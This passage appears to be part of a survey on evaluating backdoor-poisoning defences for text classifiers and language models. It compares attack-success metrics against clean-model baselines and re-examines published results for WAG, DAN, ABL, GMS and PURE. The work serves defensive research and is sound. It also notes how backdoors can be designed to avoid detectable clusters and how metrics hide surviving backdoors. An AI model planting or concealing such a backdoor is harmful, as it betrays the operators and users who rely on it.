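Here g(k) is the average output when k training examples contain the feature. For the trigger, a higher output means a stronger preference for the attacker's label. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger, by some fixed margin, than any other feature that occurs in the same number of training examples, when their strengths are compared at a chosen fraction of that number.

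They justify this by saying that a model trained on no poisoned examples should seldom give the attacker's label, so g(0) is small, while a successful attack makes the output large once all the poisoned examples are present. So at some point in between, adding one more poisoned example must make a substantial difference. This shows that the trigger is strong at that point, but not that it is stronger than every other feature.

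It also assumes that the clean-model ASR is low. Khaddaj and colleagues say that they would otherwise consider the model already compromised. That is reasonable for a small red square on an image, but clean models give BITE's target label to about 40 per cent of its rewritten SST-2 reviews. Poisoning has less room to raise that figure, so the justification is weaker.

The assumption worked well in their own tests, which used small images and eight versions of a backdoor attack. In one version, removing the examples their method had flagged raised accuracy on triggered images from 19.9 to 85.1 per cent, the same as the new model's accuracy on clean images.

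Khaddaj and colleagues' argument applies to a defender who has one dataset and doesn't know whether anyone has altered it. Excess ASR can still be used in a controlled experiment, because a researcher who pasted in the hats can train another model without them and measure the difference in ASR. For the tennis ball, the excess is zero however often it makes the model misclassify an image, because there is nothing to remove.

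Planted and natural triggers can still look different inside a model. Chen and colleagues compared the two in CodeBERT, a model for program code. Code with the planted trigger formed separate clusters in the deeper layers of a backdoored model, while code with a natural trigger stayed mixed with ordinary code in a clean model. But a defender who relies on such clusters also has to assume that a backdoor will produce them, and Khaddaj and colleagues note that an attacker who knows about this assumption can design a backdoor that doesn't.

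### Exposure and removal

The strongest argument for raw ASR is that, for whoever runs the model, an error does the same harm whatever caused it. Natural triggers can even be more dangerous, because an attacker can use them without altering the training data.

People can also trigger these responses by accident. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a variable called `jupyter_eid` made a code model say that a function opens a project when it closes an item. An operator who hears that a defence has reduced excess ASR to zero may wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

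Tao and colleagues found that Fine-pruning, a defence against poisoning that removes parts of a model that are inactive on clean inputs, hardly affected natural backdoors. Retraining a model on triggers generated to fool it worked better. It cut the ASR of one kind of natural backdoor from 95.0 to 26.9 per cent and lowered accuracy by two points. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) suggests that methods for dealing with backdoors could be adapted to spurious correlations, and vice versa, though Tao and colleagues' results suggest that the methods would need substantial changes.

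An operator is right to want the raw ASR, but it covers only one trigger, so a low figure doesn't show that a model is safe. A clean BERT model has an ASR of 8.5 per cent with the BadNets tokens on SST-2, but Tao and colleagues fooled another clean BERT model on nearly all film reviews with four well-chosen words. Raw ASR can also overstate the danger, because it counts texts that the model labels correctly after their meaning has changed.

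Raw ASR therefore measures exposure, or how often the trigger gets the attacker's label. Excess ASR measures how much of that success depends on the poisoning, and so how well a defence has removed the backdoor. The two can favour different defences. Suppose one defence returns a poisoned filter to the clean model's ASR of 54 per cent. Another also trains the filter on thousands of paraphrases and reaches 30 per cent, but a clean filter with the same extra training would score 10 per cent. An operator should prefer the second filter because it lets less abuse through, even though 20 points of its ASR still come from the backdoor. Subtracting the ordinary clean model's 54 per cent, instead of 10, would give −24 points and hide the backdoor.

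## Reading defence results against the clean model

Two papers report a clean model's ASR alongside the results of every defence, so readers can see how close each defence came to undoing the attack. Arora and colleagues tested five defences on BERT-base: ABL, Z-Defense, ONION, DAN and their own method, WAG. They ran five attacks on each of four datasets (SST-2, OLID, AG News and QNLI). Tong and colleagues worked mainly with RoBERTa-large and compared their method, GMS, with seven others on SST-2, OLID, MNLI and AG News. Their main tests used four attacks, and a separate test on SST-2 used the BITE attack.

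In both papers, most experiments poison 20 per cent of the training data, and the results are averages over three runs. Arora and colleagues report that ASR varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of at most 1.5 points on SST-2 and OLID and 1.0 on the other two datasets.

The WAG scores in the two papers are not comparable, because Arora and colleagues average six models (one clean and five with different backdoors), while Tong and colleagues average only two.

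### High scores close to the clean model's

On SST-2, WAG lowered BITE's ASR from 81.5 to 47.5 per cent, a relative cut of 42 per cent. Nearly half of the triggered reviews still get the target label, but a clean model gives that label to 41.4 per cent of the same reviews. Poisoning had raised the ASR 40.1 points above the clean model's, and WAG removed 34.0 of those points, or 85 per cent.

The table repeats this calculation for all five attacks on SST-2.

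| Attack | Undefended | After WAG | Clean model | Fall in ASR | Fall in excess ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0% | 12.7% | 8.6% | 87% | 96% |
| InsertSent | 100.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% | 96% | over 99% |
| Syntactic | 95.7% | 19.2% | 16.8% | 80% | 97% |
| LWS | 97.9% | 32.0% | 21.5% | 67% | 86% |
| BITE | 81.5% | 47.5% | 41.4% | 42% | 85% |

WAG reduces ASR much less against BITE than against LWS. Measured by excess ASR, however, it works about equally well against both, and BITE ends up closer to the clean model (6.1 points above it, compared with 10.5 for LWS). Arora and colleagues attribute the small reduction to BITE rather than to their defence, and the clean model's scores support that explanation.

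The clean model in the merge didn't cause this result. When Arora and colleagues left it out and averaged only the five backdoored models, BITE's ASR was 48.6 per cent, about one percentage point higher than with it.

WAG's effect can look small at low poisoning rates because there is little to remove. When BITE poisoned 1 per cent of the SST-2 training set, WAG lowered its ASR by only 6.8 points, to 43.9 per cent, but the backdoored model had started only about nine points above the clean one.

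On OLID, WAG lowered the Syntactic attack's ASR from 99.6 to 64.3 per cent. The defended filter still misses almost two thirds of the rewritten tweets, but a clean model misses 58.3 per cent of them. The attack therefore accounts for at most six points of the remaining ASR, or about 14 of the roughly 240 offensive tweets.

A defence's ASR means little without the clean model's ASR for comparison, as Z-Defense's results on OLID show. Z-Defense left an ASR of 59.3 per cent for the Syntactic attack, against 58.3 per cent for the clean model, and 63.1 per cent for BITE, against 30.7 per cent for the clean model. It therefore removed nearly all of the Syntactic attack's ASR above the clean model's level, but less than half of BITE's.

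Tong and colleagues' results for Z-Defense on RoBERTa-large are similar. With the defence, HiddenKiller (their name for the Syntactic attack) had a success rate of 53.9 per cent on OLID and 35.7 per cent on SST-2. The OLID rate differs from the clean model's 53.6 per cent by no more than one tweet. The SST-2 rate looks better but is 19 points above the clean model's 16.5 per cent.

Some papers on image classifiers judge defences by a fixed ASR threshold. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022) counts a defence as successful only if it brings ASR below 20 per cent, and *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) uses the same threshold. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, a clean BERT model would fail that test in eight of the 20 combinations of dataset and attack, including all five on OLID.

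A score above the clean model's doesn't prove that part of the backdoor survived, either. On OLID, WAG scores between 5 and 16 points above the clean model on every attack. The merged model may be more likely to answer "not offensive" in general, because five of its six components were trained on data in which an attacker had relabelled offensive tweets that way. Its error rate on offensive tweets without a trigger would show how much of the gap comes from this, but Arora and colleagues don't report it.

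GMS raises a similar problem, because it builds the repaired model partly from a second model. Against HiddenKiller on OLID, the repaired model had an ASR of 64.2 per cent, 10.6 points above the clean model. The second model, which Tong and colleagues had trained on a different set of abusive tweets, had an ASR of 67.1 per cent by itself, so the gap may come from that model's own weaknesses. Running GMS on a clean OLID model and measuring its ASR would help to test this. Tong and colleagues ran GMS on clean models for SST-2 and AG News but report only the accuracy, which hardly changed.

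### Scores below the clean model's

Arora and colleagues call the clean model's ASR an "approximate lower bound", and He and colleagues had earlier called it a "rough lower bound". This holds for WAG, which never scored below the clean model in the main comparison. But 23 of the 100 defence results in that comparison are lower than the clean model's (ten for DAN, seven for ABL and six for Z-Defense). Chance could explain a few of these gaps, but not most of them.

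The definition of ASR allows a defended model to score lower than a clean one. A defence that only undoes the poisoning should match the clean model's score. Most defences also change something else, and the reasons for a very low score differ between defences.

#### DAN rejects inputs

DAN's ASR for the Syntactic attack on OLID is 0.0 per cent, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. DAN filters inputs and does not repair the classifier. It scores each input by the layer at which it looks least like clean text, so looking unusual at a single layer is enough for rejection. The rewritten tweets evidently looked unusual at some layer, so DAN rejected them, including those that a clean model would also have misclassified.

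Chen and colleagues, who introduced DAN, report two error rates for it instead of an ASR. Both are computed only on inputs that the model assigns to the target label. The false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs that the filter lets through, and the false rejection rate is the share of clean inputs that it rejects.

Arora and colleagues' figures for DAN are probably false acceptance rates too. For BITE on AG News, they give 74.9 per cent with DAN and 56.1 per cent with no defence, but DAN is a filter and can only block inputs, so it can't raise the ASR. If DAN let through 74.9 per cent of the attacks that would have succeeded, the ASR would be about 42 per cent. For most of the other attacks, the undefended ASR is close to 100 per cent, so the false acceptance rate and the ASR with DAN are nearly equal.

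DAN's effect on ordinary users is also hard to judge from these results. If it rejected 5 per cent of the clean tweets that the model labels "not offensive", and each rejection counted as an error, clean accuracy on OLID would fall by about three points. Arora and colleagues report a fall of only half a point, from 82.9 to 82.4 per cent. Either DAN rejected fewer than 5 per cent of those tweets, or some rejections didn't count as errors.

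#### ABL can reverse the trigger's effect

On QNLI, ABL lowered the ASR of BadNets to 0.0 per cent and kept clean accuracy at 90.3 per cent. The clean model's ASR is 11.3 per cent. If the ABL model ignored the trigger, an ASR of 0.0 per cent would mean that it classified every source example correctly. All its errors would then be on the target class, where it would get about one example in five wrong.

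More likely, the model still detects the trigger, but the trigger now makes it less likely to predict the target label. ABL trains the model to raise its loss on examples that look poisoned, which could have this effect. On a two-class task, if the effect is strong enough, the model labels every source example with the trigger correctly.

If so, an attacker could use the same tokens to make the model misclassify genuine examples of the target class. Tests on source examples can't detect this, so a tester would need to add the trigger to genuine target-class examples and check whether accuracy falls.

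#### Z-Defense may remove natural shortcuts

Z-Defense also scored below the clean model on QNLI, with an ASR of 4.8 per cent for BadNets and 4.6 for InsertSent, against 11.3 and 11.7 for the clean model. Z-Defense's clean accuracy was about 91 per cent, one point higher than the undefended model's, so the low scores don't come from damage to the classifier.

Z-Defense's filter removes natural correlations as well as planted ones, so a model trained on the filtered data may rely less on ordinary shortcuts than a clean model does. That would be an improvement, but it would not show that Z-Defense had removed more than the whole backdoor. A clean model trained on similarly filtered data might have an equally low attack success rate.

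#### GMS can favour the other label

For BITE on SST-2, GMS reduced the ASR of RoBERTa-large to 27.9 per cent, compared with 38.3 for the clean model, a difference of about 46 of the 444 triggered reviews. But the repaired model's accuracy on clean reviews was 90.3 per cent, compared with 95.9 for the clean model, so it misclassified more than twice as many of them.

A model can make more mistakes than another and still have a lower ASR if most of its mistakes are away from the target label. The target label here is "negative", so a model that rarely labels reviews negative will have a low ASR but will also mislabel many reviews that really are negative.

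Tong and colleagues' BadNets results suggest that GMS produces such a model. If the rare tokens have no effect of their own, the published percentages give these approximate counts:

| Model | Clean accuracy | BadNets ASR | Mistakes on 444 positive reviews | Mistakes on 428 negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean SST-2 model | 95.9% | 4.1% | 18 | 18 |
| Model that GMS borrows from | 89.1% | 7.4% | 33 | 62 |
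| Backdoored model after GMS | 91.6% | 4.5% | 20 | 53 |

The repaired model mislabels about three times as many negative reviews as the clean model, but almost the same number of positive ones. Some of its parts come from a model that Tong and colleagues trained on IMDB film reviews, which may be the source of this tendency. If the attacker's target were "positive", the same tendency would raise the ASR.

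The way GMS searches for a repair could add to the problem. It scores each candidate by how much ASR falls and how much accuracy is lost, with slightly more weight on ASR. A candidate's score keeps improving as its ASR falls, even below the clean model's ASR. GMS also has to estimate ASR from training examples that look poisoned. If some are ordinary reviews, a candidate can improve its score by misclassifying them.

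Tong and colleagues largely fixed this for BadNets by specifying for GMS which examples were clean and which were poisoned. The repaired model then had an accuracy of 95.6 per cent and an ASR of 4.3 per cent, compared with 95.6 and 4.1 per cent for the clean model in that test.

They report neither such a test for BITE nor the IMDB model's ASR on it, so the cause of the 27.9 per cent remains uncertain. The result also depends on the model. On BERT-base, GMS left BITE's ASR at 49.9 per cent, 8.5 points above the clean model's, and lowered the backdoored model's clean accuracy from 92.6 to 88.9 per cent.

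### Models that give every input the same label

A defence can damage a classifier so badly that it gives every input the same label. If that is the target label, every triggered source example counts as a successful attack and the ASR is 100 per cent. Otherwise the ASR is zero. In either case, clean accuracy equals the share of the test set that has that label.

| Dataset | Constant label | ASR | Clean accuracy |
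|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Positive | 0% | 50.9% |
| SST-2 | Negative (target) | 100% | 49.1% |
| OLID | Offensive | 0% | 27.9% |
| OLID | Not offensive (target) | 100% | 72.1% |

PURE produced two of these results on RoBERTa-large. Its SST-2 scores, mentioned earlier, match the first row for all four attacks in the main tests. On OLID, against HiddenKiller, it had an attack success rate of 100.0 per cent and an accuracy of 72.1 per cent. The same kind of failure therefore gave PURE the best possible attack success rate on SST-2 and the worst on OLID.

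This filter would never flag a tweet, but its accuracy is still 72.1 per cent, compared with 84.9 for the clean model. Comparing accuracy with the share of the largest class reveals the problem, because a classifier can reach that share without learning anything.

Averaging over training runs can make such failures harder to spot. On MNLI, accuracy with PURE was only 33.8 per cent, about chance level for a task with three classes. Its ASR was 33.3 per cent for all four attacks, which on its own would suggest a partly successful defence. For HiddenKiller, that is even below the clean model's 36.9 per cent.

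One would expect these figures if all three runs had produced constant classifiers. If one run always gave "neutral", the target label, its ASR would be 100 per cent, and if the other two always gave another label, theirs would be zero, for an average of 33.3 per cent. The accuracy is also consistent with this. Of the 400 test pairs, 115 are neutral, so the first run would score 28.8 per cent, and the other two could bring the average to 33.8 per cent if both always gave the most common label.

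Tong and colleagues recognise that PURE broke these models and trace the problem to its stopping rule. PURE keeps removing attention heads until accuracy on clean data falls to a set threshold (90 per cent for SST-2). A well-trained model starts far above the threshold, so PURE removes many heads, and the later retraining doesn't repair the damage.

PURE left a working classifier on BERT-base, where Tong and colleagues followed its original settings. After the BadNets attack, the defended model had an accuracy of 92.0 per cent and an ASR of 30.1 per cent, compared with an ASR of 8.5 per cent for a clean model. Judged by ASR alone, the broken RoBERTa-large model would look better than this one.

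ABL also reduced RoBERTa-large to about chance accuracy on SST-2, between 47.4 and 51.6 per cent across the five attacks, while its ASR ranged from 1.0 to 92.9 per cent. The 1.0 per cent was for BITE, where accuracy was 51.6 per cent. That model must have labelled almost everything positive, and it probably recognised only about ten of the 428 negative reviews. On ASR alone, it still beats GMS (27.9 per cent) and the clean model (38.3 per cent).

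### Averages over several attacks

Papers often rank defences by their average ASR over several attacks, but the average can give a different impression from the results on individual attacks. On OLID, for example, Arora and colleagues report averages of 27.2 per cent for DAN, 50.5 for WAG and 42.4 for the clean model. Judged by these averages, DAN appears much better than WAG, and even better than having no backdoor.

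| Attack on OLID | Clean model | DAN | WAG | DAN minus clean | WAG minus clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 33.3% | 2.8% | 38.5% | −30.5 | +5.2 |
| InsertSent | 39.3% | 0.0% | 55.3% | −39.3 | +16.0 |
| Syntactic | 58.3% | 0.0% | 64.3% | −58.3 | +6.0 |
| LWS | 50.3% | 75.0% | 58.3% | +24.7 | +8.0 |
| BITE | 30.7% | 58.5% | 36.3% | +27.8 | +5.6 |

DAN blocks almost all inputs from three of the attacks but lets through most inputs from the other two. In the average, its very low scores offset the high ones. This effect can be larger on OLID than on the other datasets because the clean model scores so high there that a filter can score far below it. On the Syntactic attack, DAN can score at most 58.3 points below the clean model on OLID, compared with 4.0 points on AG News.

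Subtracting the clean model's average from both defences' averages doesn't change their order. Both defences face the same five attacks, so both averages fall by 42.4 points. The order changes only if scores below the clean model's count as zero excess, which makes the average excess 10.5 points for DAN and 8.2 for WAG.

The choice between WAG and DAN depends on which attacks an operator expects. DAN would be much safer if they were mainly paraphrased tweets, provided that it didn't reject too many ordinary tweets. An operator who didn't know which attack to expect might prefer WAG, because its largest gap above the clean model is 16.0 points, compared with 27.8 for DAN.

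Averaging over datasets as well can be even more misleading. Across all 20 combinations of dataset and attack, DAN's scores range from 0.0 to 79.9 per cent. Their average is 19.8 per cent, close enough to the clean model's average of 19.6 to make it look as if DAN almost exactly undoes the poisoning.

The average attack success rate also depends on which attacks a paper includes. A clean RoBERTa-large model averages 8.9 per cent over Tong and colleagues' four main attacks on SST-2. Including BITE would raise the average to 14.8 per cent, so a defence that restored the clean model perfectly would look about six points worse. Averages from papers that use different attacks are therefore not comparable, even for the same model and dataset.

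The same problem can arise within one paper. Li, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching*, combine parts of two backdoored models and average the ASR for the two attacks. On SST-2, the average was 22.0 per cent for BadNets with InsertSent and 34.1 per cent for BadNets with HiddenKiller. The clean model's averages for the same pairs were 3.2 and 10.3 per cent, so more than half of the 12-point difference is also present in a model with no backdoor.

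A clean model's ASR can differ even more between datasets. *Patronus* (2025) reports a clean-model ASR of 0.4 per cent on Enron, a set of spam and ordinary emails, and 30.9 per cent on OLID. Against an attack called NeuBA, a pruning defence left an ASR of 35.0 per cent on SST-5, which has five grades of sentiment, and 13.6 per cent on AG News. But these results are similarly far above the clean model's ASR on each dataset, by 9.7 and 8.0 points.

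On IMDB reviews, NeuBA reached an attack success rate of only 11.2 per cent with no defence, compared with 9.3 per cent for the clean model. There was almost no backdoor effect to remove, so a low score there is little evidence of how well a defence works, although it still lowers the defence's average attack success rate.

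## Measures that subtract or replace the clean-model rate

Excess ASR, a model's attack success rate minus the clean model's, can be positive or negative. Shen and colleagues proposed a metric that makes the same subtraction but drops the sign. They call it the attack success rate difference (ASRD):

ASRD = |ASR(poisoned model) − ASR(clean model)|

Both models classify the same triggered test set. Shen and colleagues use ASRD to rate attacks, where a higher value should mean a stronger backdoor. They also use it to rate defences by replacing the poisoned model with the defended one, in which case a lower value should mean a better defence.

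### Where ASRD fails

Dropping the sign hardly matters for attacks, because a poisoned model nearly always scores above a clean one, but it matters a great deal for defences. If one defended model scores 10 points below the clean model and another scores 10 points above it, both get the same ASRD, although the first lets fewer attacks through.

In Arora and colleagues' results for the Syntactic attack on OLID, DAN blocks every attack but scores worse on ASRD than no defence. The clean model's ASR is 58.3 per cent. The undefended model's ASR is 99.6 per cent, which gives an ASRD of 41.3 points, while DAN's ASR is 0.0 per cent, which gives an ASRD of 58.3 points.

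Penalising very low scores makes some sense, since a broken classifier can produce them too. But ASRD can't distinguish a broken classifier from one that works, because a filter that flagged every tweet as offensive would also have an ASR of zero and an ASRD of 58.3.

Without the sign, readers can't always recover the original score either. Shen and colleagues tested their own defence, Trigger Breaker, which blends pairs of training examples and shuffles the words in sentences. BERT defended this way had an ASRD of 17.7 points against the syntactic attack on SST-2. The clean model's ASR was 25.5 per cent, so the defended model's was either 43.1 or 7.8 per cent. The higher figure is more likely, because on OLID and AG News the clean rates are so low that the defended model must have scored above them.

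Their comparison with ONION has another problem. In all six results for the syntactic attack, the ASRD they give for ONION equals the undefended ASRD to two decimal places. ONION deletes words, so it should have changed at least a few predictions. The figures given for ONION are probably the undefended ones, in which case the comparison doesn't show how well ONION works.

ASRD's main weakness as a measure of attacks is its ceiling. An attack can succeed on at most 100 per cent of examples, so its ASRD can't exceed 100 minus the clean-model rate. On OLID, the ceiling is 69.3 points for BITE but only 41.7 for the Syntactic attack. The Syntactic attack comes within half a point of its ceiling and still gets a much lower ASRD than BITE, which falls nine points short of its own.

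Despite these faults, subtracting the clean-model rate can change what a result means. Eggen and colleagues attack image classifiers by strengthening a direction the model has already learned. They measure the backdoor's effect as the difference in ASR between the backdoored and clean models, but they don't apply the same comparison to defences. They conclude that no defence neutralised the attack without making the model unusable.

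In one test by Eggen and colleagues, the trigger makes a model mistake one type of blood cell (erythroblasts) for another (basophils). ASR was 90 per cent for the backdoored model and 49 per cent for the clean one. Limiting the size of the model's weights reduced ASR to 54 per cent, and adding random noise to them reduced it to 55. The researchers let each defence reduce clean accuracy by at most 5 per cent. On this pair of classes, both defences removed most of the increase in ASR that the backdoor had caused.

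### Rescaled excess

One way to deal with the ceiling is to divide by it. If c is the clean-model ASR in per cent, then:

rescaled excess = (ASR − c) / (100 − c)

The numerator is the signed excess ASR. The denominator is the share of source examples that the clean model did not assign to the target label, which is the most that poisoning could add to the ASR. For the Syntactic attack on OLID, the ratio is 41.3/41.7, or 99 per cent. For BITE on SST-2, with an ASR of 81.5 per cent and a clean rate of 41.4 per cent, it is 40.1/58.6, or 68 per cent. The ratios differ by about 31 percentage points, although the two attacks have almost the same ASRD.

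The table applies both measures to the same two attacks before and after two defences.

| Attack and defence | ASR | Clean model | ASRD | Rescaled excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic on OLID, undefended | 99.6% | 58.3% | 41.3 | 99% |
| Syntactic on OLID, WAG | 64.3% | 58.3% | 6.0 | 14% |
| Syntactic on OLID, DAN | 0.0% | 58.3% | 58.3 | −140% |
| BITE on SST-2, undefended | 81.5% | 41.4% | 40.1 | 68% |
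| BITE on SST-2, WAG | 47.5% | 41.4% | 6.1 | 10% |
| BITE on SST-2, DAN | 79.9% | 41.4% | 38.5 | 66% |

Toxicologists use the same formula, known as Abbott's correction, to test insecticides, because some insects die even without treatment. If 20 per cent of the untreated controls and 60 per cent of the treated insects die, the corrected death rate is 40/80, so the insecticide killed half of the insects that would otherwise have lived.

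The correction assumes that insects that would have died without treatment also die with it. This is a safe assumption for insecticides, which don't keep insects alive. The equivalent assumption for classifiers is that the other model misclassifies every example the clean model misclassifies. This is much less safe, because a model with different training may get some of those examples right.

To read the result as the backdoor's success rate on all examples, one must also assume that the backdoor works as often on examples the clean model gets wrong as on the rest. This is doubtful for BITE, because poisoning strengthens the model's response to words that may already mislead a clean model. The backdoor therefore probably works more often on the reviews that the clean model gets wrong. If it worked on 90 per cent of those and 68 per cent of the others, its overall success rate would be about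 77 per cent.

Rescaling also magnifies small differences when the clean rate is high. In two of Eggen and colleagues' tests on vision transformers, the backdoored model's ASR was four points above the clean model's. The rescaled excess is 100 per cent in the test where ASR rose from 96 to 100 per cent, but 44 per cent in the test where it rose from 91 to 95. The 91 per cent clean rate has a margin of error of six points, so the true rate could be above 95 per cent, which would make the rescaled excess negative.

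Scores below zero are hard to compare between datasets because the lowest possible score depends only on the clean rate. A filter that blocked every triggered input would score −140 per cent against the Syntactic attack on OLID, but −4 per cent against InsertSent on SST-2, where the clean rate is 3.8 per cent.

Rescaling divides the scores of all defences against a single attack by the same number, so it can't change the order of the defences or the relative fall in excess. For example, WAG removed 85 per cent of BITE's excess on SST-2, with or without rescaling. Rescaling is therefore most useful for comparing attacks or datasets with different clean rates.

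### Comparing the models example by example

Both measures use only two totals, so many changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a test set has 1,000 source examples, of which the clean model assigns 414 to the target label and a defended model assigns 475, the same rates as for BITE and WAG on SST-2. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Examples assigned to the target label by | Few changes | Many changes |
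|---|---|---|
| Both models | 414 | 275 |
| The defended model only (new failures) | 61 | 200 |
| The clean model only (repaired) | 0 | 139 |
| Neither model | 525 | 386 |

The excess is 61 examples in both columns. In the first, the defended model fails on every example the clean model fails on, plus 61 more. In the second, it has 200 new failures but corrects 139 of the clean model's. The totals alone are consistent with anywhere from 61 to 475 new failures. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the expected number would be about 278.

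The rescaled excess is 61/586, or 10 per cent, in both columns, but it equals the share of new failures only in the first. In the second, the defended model fails on 200 of the 586 examples that the clean model resisted, or 34 per cent. The two figures differ because the formula is valid only when there are no repairs, and the second column has 139.

Many new failures could mean that part of the backdoor survived while the defence also made the model better at handling awkward text. They could also be ordinary variation, since two clean models trained separately will disagree on some examples. Using the same random seed may not prevent this. In *TARE*, a study of image classifiers, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) note that sharing a seed between a poisoned model and its clean counterpart fixes the order of the training data but not the resulting model.

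A tester can measure this variation by training a second clean model and comparing it with the first. If the second has 130 new failures and 130 repairs, most of the changes in the right-hand column could have happened without poisoning, but about 70 of the new failures would still need explaining.

Pairing also makes the estimated excess more precise. If the tester treats the two rates as coming from separate samples, the excess of 6.1 points has a margin of error of about 4.3 points. With the paired counts, the margin is 1.5 points in the first column and 3.6 in the second. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the examples on which the models disagree.

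The counts don't show why an example changed, but comparing the two models' results identifies which texts to read. If the texts in the 200 new failures still clearly have their original meaning, the defended model has a problem that the clean one doesn't. The 275 examples on which both models fail remain ambiguous, because either a surviving backdoor or the weakness found in the clean model could alone cause the defended model to fail.

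### Robust accuracy

ASR measures only how often the model gives the target label. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large benchmark for image classifiers, also reports robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their original class. A model can't give an input both its original label and the target label, so on source examples ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 100 per cent.

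With two classes, ASR and robust accuracy add up to exactly 100 per cent, provided the model labels every input, so robust accuracy adds no information beyond ASR. WAG's ASR of 64.3 per cent on OLID's rewritten tweets means a robust accuracy of 35.7 per cent, compared with 41.7 per cent for the clean model.

With more than two classes, robust accuracy can reveal failures that a low ASR hides. An AG News classifier that answered "business" to everything would have an ASR of zero, because the target label is "sports". Its robust accuracy would be only 33 per cent, since business items make up a third of the source examples. On SST-2, a model that answered "positive" to everything would have a robust accuracy of 100 per cent.

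Wu and colleagues treat the gap between 100 per cent and the sum of the two rates as a sign of how well a defence recovers the correct label. The gap grew with the number of classes, from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) to GTSRB (43), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200). They suggest that recovery is harder when there are more labels to choose from.

Ordinary errors probably account for much of this gap. Without any attack, one of their standard models gets 42 per cent of Tiny ImageNet images wrong, and few of those errors will land on any one of the 200 labels. A clean model would therefore show a gap of roughly 40 points even if the trigger had no effect. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of model gets only 6 per cent wrong. Ordinary errors don't fully explain how the datasets rank, though, because GTSRB has a larger gap than CIFAR-10 but an error rate of only 2 per cent.

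Robust accuracy therefore needs a clean-model baseline too. *BadActs* (2024), which introduces a defence for text classifiers, reports an unattacked model's accuracy on clean and poisoned text and calls these figures theoretical upper bounds. They are useful reference points, but a defended model could exceed them if it handled unusual text better than the clean model.

Like ASR, robust accuracy also penalises a model for correctly labelling a text whose meaning the trigger has changed.

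### Defence effectiveness rating

The defence effectiveness rating (DER) combines the two standard scores into one number between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues credit it to *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023). With all rates written as fractions:

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

The falls in ASR and accuracy are both measured from the undefended, backdoored model. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts ASR from 100 per cent to zero without losing accuracy scores 1.

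The DER formula doesn't include the clean model's ASR, so a perfect repair doesn't always score 1. If a defence brings the ASR down to exactly the clean model's and costs no accuracy, its DER is (1 + excess)/2, where the excess is the undefended model's ASR minus the clean model's. This is 0.997 for BadNets on AG News but 0.71 for the Syntactic attack on OLID. The table compares the OLID repair with other results on the same tweets.

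| Model | ASR | Clean accuracy | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.6% | 82.9% | 0.50 |
| WAG | 64.3% | 84.5% | 0.68 |
| Perfect repair | 58.3% | No loss | 0.71 |
| Filter that flags every tweet | 0.0% | 27.9% | 0.72 |
| DAN | 0.0% | 82.4% | 1.00 |

Under DER, a useless filter that flags every tweet scores slightly higher than a perfect repair, because DER gives one point of ASR the same weight as one point of accuracy. The filter lowers ASR by 99.6 points and loses 55 points of accuracy, for a net gain of 44.6 points. A perfect repair can lower ASR by only 41.3 points.

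Researchers still use DER to compare defences. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses it for a method that rejects suspicious inputs. The paper counts every rejected input as mishandled, so the method can't reject clean inputs without lowering its clean accuracy. But the paper sets the rejection threshold to maximise DER, which requires knowing the ASR at each threshold, and someone who didn't know the trigger couldn't measure that.

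When attackers poisoned only 0.1 per cent of the training data, the method's best online version averaged a DER of 0.63, against 0.59 for the strongest competitor. Doing nothing scores 0.5, so these figures are better read as gains of 0.13 and 0.09. The possible gain also depends on how well the attacks worked at that poisoning rate, because a weak attack leaves little ASR to remove.

#### Gains in accuracy

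DER counts a rise in clean accuracy as no change. Xu and colleagues found that this hides a fault in how BackdoorBench trains some of its backdoored models. Training normally ends with smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights. For three of the benchmark's 16 attacks, the first reduction is set to come after 100 passes through the data, when training has already stopped. The resulting models are less accurate than they should be, and defences that include further training tend to raise their accuracy.

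Xu and colleagues tested whether removing the backdoor caused these gains by running the same defences on a "twin", a model trained the same way but with almost no poisoned images. They call the twin's loss of accuracy the "tare", after the container weight that a shopkeeper subtracts. They averaged the results over three defences that retrain the model.

| Attack settings | Twin's change in accuracy, original schedule | Twin's change in accuracy, swapped schedule |
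|---|---|---|
| WaNet | +1.84 points | −0.78 points |
| BadNets | −0.50 points | +2.08 points |

WaNet's original training schedule never lowers the learning rate, while BadNets' does. Swapping the schedules reversed the sign of the accuracy change for both attacks, so the gains came from incomplete training and not from removing a backdoor. Two of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full use such results to claim that their defence does not reduce accuracy.

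The twin's accuracy is the counterpart of the clean-model ASR, and it can reveal damage that the usual accuracy figure misses. Against BadNets, a defence called SAU appears to lower accuracy by 1.39 points, but it lowers the twin's by 2.70. ABL lowered the accuracy of the BadNets twins by 33.2 points on average, perhaps because it looks for suspicious training examples to unlearn even when there are hardly any.

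The same test could be useful for text. WAG raised clean accuracy on OLID by 1.6 points in the Syntactic experiment, a gain that DER counts as zero. Merging a clean model with the other models from that experiment would show whether the gain was related to the attack.

Xu and colleagues' rule for accepting a twin would need to change for text, however. Their twins are usually trained with ten poisoned images, because BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, and they accept a twin only if its ASR is below 5 per cent. A clean BERT model would fail that test with all five triggers on OLID, where its ASR is at least 30.7 per cent. A better rule for text would require the twin's ASR to be close to that of a model that had never seen the trigger.

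All defences against an attack share one clean-model ASR, but each has its own tare, so subtracting the tare can reorder defences even against a single attack. Against BadNets, fine-tuning appears to lower accuracy by 1.01 points and SAU by 1.39. Subtracting the tares leaves losses of 0.88 points for fine-tuning and −1.31 for SAU, so SAU now has the smaller loss. Xu and colleagues don't treat these remainders as the true accuracy loss from removing the backdoor, because the poisoned model and its twin start with different accuracies.

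### False triggered rate

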